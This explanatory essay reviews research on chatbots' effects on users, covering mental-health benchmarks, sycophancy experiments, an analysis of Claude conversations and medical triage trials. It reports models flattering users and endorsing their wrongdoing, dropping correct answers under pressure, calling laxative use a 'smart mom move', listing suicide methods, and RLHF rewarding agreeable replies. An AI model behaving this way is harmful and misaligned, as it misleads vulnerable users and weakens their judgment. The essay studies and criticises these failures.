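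Those tests used short exchanges, but real crises often develop over many messages. In May 2026 the Seattle company mpathic released mPACT, a set of tests in which clinicians design the conversations and grade the replies. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Graders look at whether the model detects the risk and interprets it correctly, and how well it responds. They give more weight to the more dangerous scenarios.

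Models did best on suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score of the six models, and GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but did not always offer help actively enough. All six did worse on eating disorders, with scores close to neutral. GeekWire describes a conversation in which a user mentioned putting a laxative in a protein smoothie, and the model called this a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand. There were serious failures on suicide too, including one model that gave a user with suicidal thoughts a list of methods.

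The model may have given the smoothie reply because it did not notice that wellbeing was at stake, an explanation for bad answers that HumaneBench's three conditions do not address. It probably had plenty of text about laxative abuse to draw on, and telling it to prioritise wellbeing might not have helped. People rarely say that they are at risk. In mPACT, the model has to infer the risk from remarks about dieting and discipline, whereas in the RAND test someone had already identified the person as suicidal.

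mpathic has a financial interest in the subject. Its release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), discloses that the company works with several leading AI laboratories whose models it may have tested, and states that it applies the same standards to all. This interest could bias the results in either direction, since a firm that sells safety work benefits when models look unsafe, while its clients would like to look better than their rivals. Outsiders cannot freely check the results because mpathic gives the data only to people it approves. The broad finding that chatbots handle obvious danger better than disguised danger is easier to trust than the ranking of models. mPACT does not cover stigma, so it cannot show whether that problem has faded.

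### Newer models under pressure

The largest test of more recent models is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026). Its 809 criteria come from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Of these criteria, 460 describe something a model should do and 349 describe something it should avoid. For each criterion, a model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model then played the user for six turns with each of ten chatbots, producing 48,540 conversations. The chatbots included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, all newer than the models in HumaneBench.

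The simulated user's hidden aim is to make the chatbot fail. For example, if the criterion is that the chatbot should leave a decision to the user, the simulated user keeps demanding an answer and may mention a deadline on the third turn.

| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
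| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The newer models were better at adding helpful content than at leaving out harmful content. They often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but in emotional conversations they avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names and endearments 13.3% of the time. HumaneBench had found that models were weak at respecting users' attention, so this weakness has persisted, at least under pressure. The models were also 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to offer emotional support without cues that encourage dependence.

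MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a conversation similar to the woman's case. A user asked for help with a job decision, and the model first offered a balanced way to think it through. When the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the job down. A test that covered only one reply would have recorded just the good beginning.

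These percentages do not measure how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use. Experts rated 71% of a sample of the conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model, and most people are not trying to make a chatbot fail. Some of the criteria are also debatable, such as those on inviting the person to keep talking. A counsellor does this by asking "And how did your sister take it?", and *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* treats too little listening as a fault. The ImpactBench team is still reviewing several of its definitions.

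### What the graders can judge

With 48,540 conversations to grade, people can check only a small share. ImpactBench's checks are unusually thorough, and they show how far an automated grader can be trusted. When the grader judged the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of cases. Its verdicts matched the majority view of an outside panel of experts in 83.3% of cases. Since two raters who guessed would agree about half the time here, a fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement over guessing:

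(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.67

That is respectable, but the experts agreed less well with one another. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the criterion. On the criteria at the low end, the experts hardly share an opinion for a grader to match, so a precise pass rate hides their disagreement.

Technical choices also affect the results. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' ratings agree best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. Bavaresco (2025) notes that several earlier studies found substantial biases in models used as graders, though those studies often relied on few datasets and models.

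Different tests can reward opposite things. Kumar and colleagues' raters scored advice on how clearly and thoroughly it dealt with the problem, on the grounds that people are more likely to try a clear path. The Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* counts directive advice and problem-solving among the habits that may leave users less room to reflect for themselves. A model trained to do well on one of these tests could easily do worse on the other. More accurate grading would not settle which test is right, because the disagreement is partly about what a good life involves and partly about how each kind of reply affects people.

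Grading cannot answer the second part, which is a factual question, as HumaneBench's founder, Erika Anderson, acknowledged in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*. The MIT Media Lab team warns that a model can pass a test of supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. A response that fails such a test might also help someone. The chatbot that told its user to turn the job down failed on agency, but if the job was a bad one, its advice might have left a real person in that position better off.

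## Why do chatbots tell people what they want to hear?

A man promises to be at his girlfriend's birthday dinner but stays late at work and doesn't text her until an hour after it has started. She stops speaking to him, and he asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. The chatbot could reply, "You were under a lot of pressure, and a supportive partner would understand that." It could also reply, "That sounds like a stressful evening, but she sat there for an hour not knowing where you were. I'd apologise for that before explaining about work." A model that has learned from many written accounts of such arguments can produce either reply, and post-training largely determines which one he gets.

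### From raters' preferences to a model's habits

Suppose a developer shows both replies to raters, and 60% prefer A. They may prefer A even if they don't think the man was right, because it is gentler on him and they won't have to deal with the consequences in his relationship.

The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual version, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other:

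score of A − score of B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without straying too far from how it wrote before. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^β, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A larger β amplifies the raters' mild preference for A. If the chatbot gave reply A 30% of the time before this training and B otherwise, it gives A 39% of the time when β is 1, 76% when β is 5 and 96% when β is 10.

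*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. When training changes the model only slightly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections, and less common if they score lower. Little changes if the model almost never agreed before training. Agreement can become less common even when raters usually prefer it, because the scores are logarithmic and give great weight to lopsided results. A few agreeing replies that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that are narrowly preferred.

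To measure how often agreement scores higher, they took factual questions on which the user favours a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but a rater could look up the correct answers. The man's question has no answer to look up, so there is probably less to offset the appeal of the gentler reply.

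Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the bias is worst when people rate replies to their own messages, because they are the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. Chatbots collect such ratings through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and none of the company's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI released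 it. The company started withdrawing the update four days after the release began. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Experiments on real conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often models side with users and how this affects people. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They calculated the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position on it.

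On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design, though some individual readers may have sided with the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's headline claim is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is best read as a gap in percentage points.

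The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either supported or disapproved of their actions in the conflict. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive replies, in points on seven-point scales.

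| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
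| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people discussed real conflicts with a chatbot, those whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more in the right than the others. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour (95% confidence interval for the drop: 0.22 to 0.75 points). Still, they rated the chatbot's replies more highly and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those the chatbot had supported apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised.

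The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, just as reply A leaves out the girlfriend's hour of waiting. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a developer can keep the sympathy and remove only the endorsement, as reply B does. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

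The main weakness of these experiments is the control condition. The other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues report that they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. It is also unknown who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some of the people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

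In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt more understood by their chatbot, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a standardised effect of 0.20. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The researchers suggest that the chatbot made people feel nearly as understood as their friends and family did, which made real company seem less satisfying by comparison. The data fit this explanation, but the trial did not directly manipulate how people compared the two.

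### Signs of undermined judgment in Claude conversations

Experiments show what effects flattery can have, but not how often it has them in ordinary use. Two Anthropic researchers and two outside colleagues looked for signs of these effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so an automated grader, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

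| Risk | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

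Severe cases were rare overall, but personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Conversations that risked distorting beliefs most often did so through sycophantic validation, and their most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, as in the man's question. Users generally invited these replies by asking things like "am I wrong?", and they rarely challenged the answers.

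The grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found a user adopting a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and a user acting against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These counts are probably too low, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

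Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these cases by users' expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

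The ratings came from different conversations, and nobody rated the same one twice, so they do not show that people liked the advice at first and regretted it later. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and the study cannot show how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply.

### Satisfaction ratings as a measure of benefit

The man with the angry girlfriend rates the chatbot's reply before he has spoken to her, and the reply is a judgment of his own conduct. Asking him again a month later would help with the timing. But if reply A persuaded him that she was unreasonable and he left her, he might rate it even more highly. The favourable ratings from users with false beliefs suggest that this can happen. His girlfriend also has a stake in the advice, but she doesn't rate it.

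*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that users' approval reflects quality. The researchers used system prompts to create different versions of GPT-5.4-mini, then repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. When challenged, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default.

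Users rated the model lower when it was more independent, but they did not notice, or did not mind, when a version would abandon almost any correct answer if challenged. They may have had little chance to notice, because the policy questions had no agreed answer. The finished emails were of similar quality whichever version gave feedback, so lower satisfaction with a version did not mean worse emails. With only about 50 people using each version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences.

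Low ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. High ratings are much weaker evidence that advice did someone good. In the *Science* experiments, people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to make peace, so a developer choosing by ratings would have kept that one. A hedonist would still count the pleasure of feeling understood as a real, if brief, benefit.

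A reward model's scores can differ from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 invented conversations designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often this happened. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such replies than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

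### An optional mode for long-term wellbeing

In August 2026, Anderson and colleagues proposed an optional wellbeing mode, offered alongside the ordinary assistant, in which users would choose one of three roles for the model. A concierge would do what they ask, a collaborator would think the problem through with them, and a coach would challenge them. The man could have a concierge write an indignant text to his girlfriend, while a coach might first ask him how the evening had been for her.

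Such a mode would need to learn from something other than immediate approval. The option in the proposal that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging users to consider another person's perspective or comforting them without endorsing their version of events. Training a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out would take more. Following up with users and favouring the conversations that led to greater clarity or less regret would take the most.

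Regret would be a risky target on its own. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, and a model could reduce regret by convincing people that they had been right. Anderson and colleagues also list accurate beliefs and better relationships among the outcomes worth measuring. Measuring these would help, but the man's own answers would be unreliable evidence of either, and a follow-up survey would not normally include his girlfriend.

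An easier alternative is to change the instructions or the interface instead of the training. The paper argues that training a model for approval will keep counteracting such changes. That may be true over long conversations, but Naveed and Fain raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points with only a system prompt.

The charge of paternalism is that a company would decide what is good for people and train a chatbot to press it on them. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose and overrule the mode, and would have the model base each challenge on the evidence or on goals the user had stated. If the man had said that he wanted the relationship to last, the coach could point out that his text might end it, but should not tell him that he ought to want it to last. They also want audits of defaults and labels, which can steer people even when the mode is optional.

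Leaving the choice to users is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it limits whom the coach mode can help. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one, especially during a quarrel. On a calmer day, they might choose to be challenged even knowing that they would sometimes resent it. A provider could test this by offering the coach mode when people open an account and checking how many still use it after their next argument.

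## Does a chatbot's medical knowledge reach the people who consult it?

Medical advice is easier to check than relationship advice, because doctors can usually agree on questions such as whether a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance. Researchers can therefore check both a chatbot's answer and what the person who asked took away from it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

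### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

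The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

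The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The trial ran in autumn 2024 and all three models are long out of date, so the scores below are only of historical interest.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
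| Participant named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | about 47% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group's figure for conditions is an estimate. The paper reports that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, their odds were 0.5, which gives

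0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88, and 0.88 / (1 + 0.88) = 0.47

People who used a chatbot were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who used their usual sources. Across all groups, participants chose the right level of care in 43% of responses, compared with 20% for random guessing, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. With 600 responses in each group, the trial would usually have detected a difference of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit or harm. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency of the problem.

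The two tasks went wrong in different ways. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, and most of that knowledge failed to reach the participants' answers. On the level of care, the models were right only 56.3% of the time on average even with the full scenario, so they had less to pass on. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, told the New York Times that models train mainly on textbooks and case reports and get far less exposure to the decisions doctors learn to make through experience. (The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) carries the article.)

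People who had used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although their answers were no better than the control group's. As in the experiments on flattery, users' approval was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had helped them.

### Where the information was lost

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The Star prints what two participants wrote to GPT-4o about him. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and ordinary painkillers. The other described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room because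 the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

The first participant had read that the pain was sudden but left it out, perhaps without realising that it mattered. GPT-4o's reply included no question about how the headache had started. Even without that detail there was reason for concern, since its reply in the other conversation linked a stiff neck and sensitivity to light with meningitis.

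Omissions like this were common. When the researchers read 30 conversations, they found that users had begun 16 of them with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. A participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The models also made mistakes. Two started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail, and one recommended both Australia's emergency number and part of an American phone number in the same conversation.

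Users also often failed to name relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but only about a third of users named one afterwards. Correct suggestions usually came mixed with wrong ones, as the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by a GP who co-authored the trial, reports that participants did not always notice or remember a diagnosis the chatbot had mentioned.

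Roughly, out of 100 conversations, the models could have named a relevant condition in 95 and did so in 69, while the user named one in about 34. The drop between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer was therefore at least as large as the drop between the scenario and the reply. These steps are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers asked the models outright for possible conditions, whereas a participant may have asked only what to do. Some participants may also have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

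The trial differs from real illness in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Real patients feel their symptoms rather than recalling them from a written description, and they have a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But someone who is frightened or feverish may explain things less well than a paid volunteer. The comparison with usual sources also depends on how good those sources are. The NHS website is free and written for the public, so a chatbot might compare better in a country without anything like it.

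### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset, on the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

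Participants in the trial had to pick out the relevant facts, put them into words, and then decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. Exam questions don't test these steps because they supply the relevant facts, usually in medical language, along with a short list of possible answers.

Simulated patients did not reproduce the human results, even though they hold a conversation with the chatbot. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

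In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. A likely reason for the weak relationship is that one model played every patient, so the descriptions of symptoms varied little, and its medical knowledge influenced which symptoms it mentioned. ImpactBench also relies on simulated users, so its scores may not predict results for people well either.

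### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench grades how a model replies to a health conversation, which is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice exam. Doctors write criteria for each conversation. Each describes something a reply might contain and carries points, which are negative if the content would be harmful or unhelpful. An automated grader decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

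Suppose the criteria for the student's headache gave 10 points for telling him to seek emergency care, 6 for asking how the pain began and 4 for explaining the danger in plain words, and deducted 8 for suggesting rest at home. A reply that told him to seek emergency care and explained the danger plainly, but didn't ask how the pain began, would earn 14 of the 20 available points, or 70%.

This method favours long replies, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On the original HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The table gives the adjusted scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including the GPT-6 Astra scores that the company corrected on September 22 after finding an error in its test set-up. HealthBench Hard includes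 only the difficult conversations, Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on, and Professional covers tasks that clinicians bring to a model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

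On the original test, the ranking of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra depends on the adjustment for length. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before the adjustment and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9, but GPT-5.5's replies were about 550 characters longer. Some penalty for length seems right, because the Oxford participants missed many correct suggestions. How large it should be depends on how length affects readers, which the test's criteria don't measure.

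OpenAI believes that the best models are close to HealthBench's "noise ceiling", so the remaining differences between them may reflect inconsistencies in the test more than the quality of the replies. It recommends tracking further progress with HealthBench Professional, on which its newer models have gained most. But clinicians know which symptoms to report and can often recognise a wrong suggestion, so gains on that test are weak evidence about the people in the Oxford trial. All four versions of HealthBench grade the model's replies without testing whether a patient understood them.

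### Newer models and ChatGPT Health

Newer models seem better at triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded each of three models on 150 responses to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the level of care the researchers had set in advance 77.3% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.7% and Grok 4.1 63.3%. On high-risk questions, their advice was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of responses respectively. The 2024 models in the Oxford trial recommended the correct level of care 56.3% of the time on average, but on different scenarios, so the comparison is only weak evidence of progress.

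Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

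That figure comes from only two illnesses. Of the 33 responses that were not urgent enough, 28 concerned a severe asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the product recognised every emergency. It seems to handle textbook emergencies well but struggle when the danger depends on how a condition is likely to develop. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing adequately, then explained it away.

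ChatGPT Health also often recommended seeing a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home. It did so in 34% of these cases when the description included examination findings and test results, and in 95% when it included only symptoms and medical history, which is all that most people at home can provide. In borderline cases, adding that friends or family had played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, though most of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

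The product had to choose one of four levels of care, whereas in ordinary use it might have hedged or asked a question. No patients took part, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get worse advice because they leave things out. That is reasonable for the first message, but unlike a fixed case description, a real user can also answer the product's questions.

### Could better questions close the gap?

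Bean and colleagues accept that newer models are likely to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. The more hopeful view is that the 2024 models failed largely because they waited for users to supply the right facts, and that newer models ask for them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the one in the trial. That is a large change in behaviour, but the figure doesn't measure whether the questions draw out the relevant facts.

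Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026) looked at which questions recent models ask first. They gave four cases to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each case opens with a vague message and turns out to be potentially serious. In one, a patient who is vomiting blames food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped insulin and is breathing strangely, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis.

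In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on managing at home before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions, but a sick person might read the advice and close the chat without answering. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about long-term illness or regular medication.

The researchers then added a system prompt telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case was before giving any advice. With this prompt, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, and all of them asked at least three relevant questions, compared with 8 without it. The models could already ask before advising, just as HumaneBench's models could already write higher-scoring replies. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.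 The researchers ran only four cases, once per model and condition, which is enough to show that this behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested whether an interview helps people who are actually ill. It randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit users to one of five versions of a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini model. One version let the user lead, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four kept asking about the symptoms, using either a doctor's standard list of questions or questions the model chose. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers compared the top five with the diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them.

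The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the version that let users lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the versions differed in their instructions, the gain came from the questioning and not from extra medical knowledge. Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, though they could not ask their own questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

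This is good evidence that asking questions can reduce the first loss, between what patients know and what the chatbot learns. We learn little from it about the second, between what the chatbot says and what users take from it. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what participants believed after reading it or where they went for care. A list of five possibilities could make the second loss worse, since the Oxford participants had trouble choosing among two or three. To reduce that loss, a chatbot could end its interview with one clear recommendation and the main reason for it, then ask users to say back what they plan to do.

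Researchers could test whether newer models have narrowed the gap for users by repeating the Oxford trial with three groups: one using a current chatbot with its default settings, one using the same chatbot instructed to question users before advising them, and one using their usual sources. They would need to record whether the user told the chatbot the decisive fact, whether the chatbot gave the right advice, and whether the user then chose the right level of care. If the questions improved only the first two outcomes, the remaining problem would be how chatbots explain their advice or whether people trust it.

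The last step would be to observe what patients do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice on symptoms mostly measured what people intended to do. Breda and colleagues sent participants who had not yet seen a professional a reminder two weeks later to report any diagnosis. They could easily have used the same message to ask whether these participants had sought care, where, and how soon.

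## Does following a chatbot's personal advice make people better off?

People in the Oxford trial often failed to retain what the chatbot had told them, but everyday advice is easier to remember. For example, if a chatbot tells someone who sleeps badly to keep her phone out of the bedroom, she will know two weeks later whether she did.

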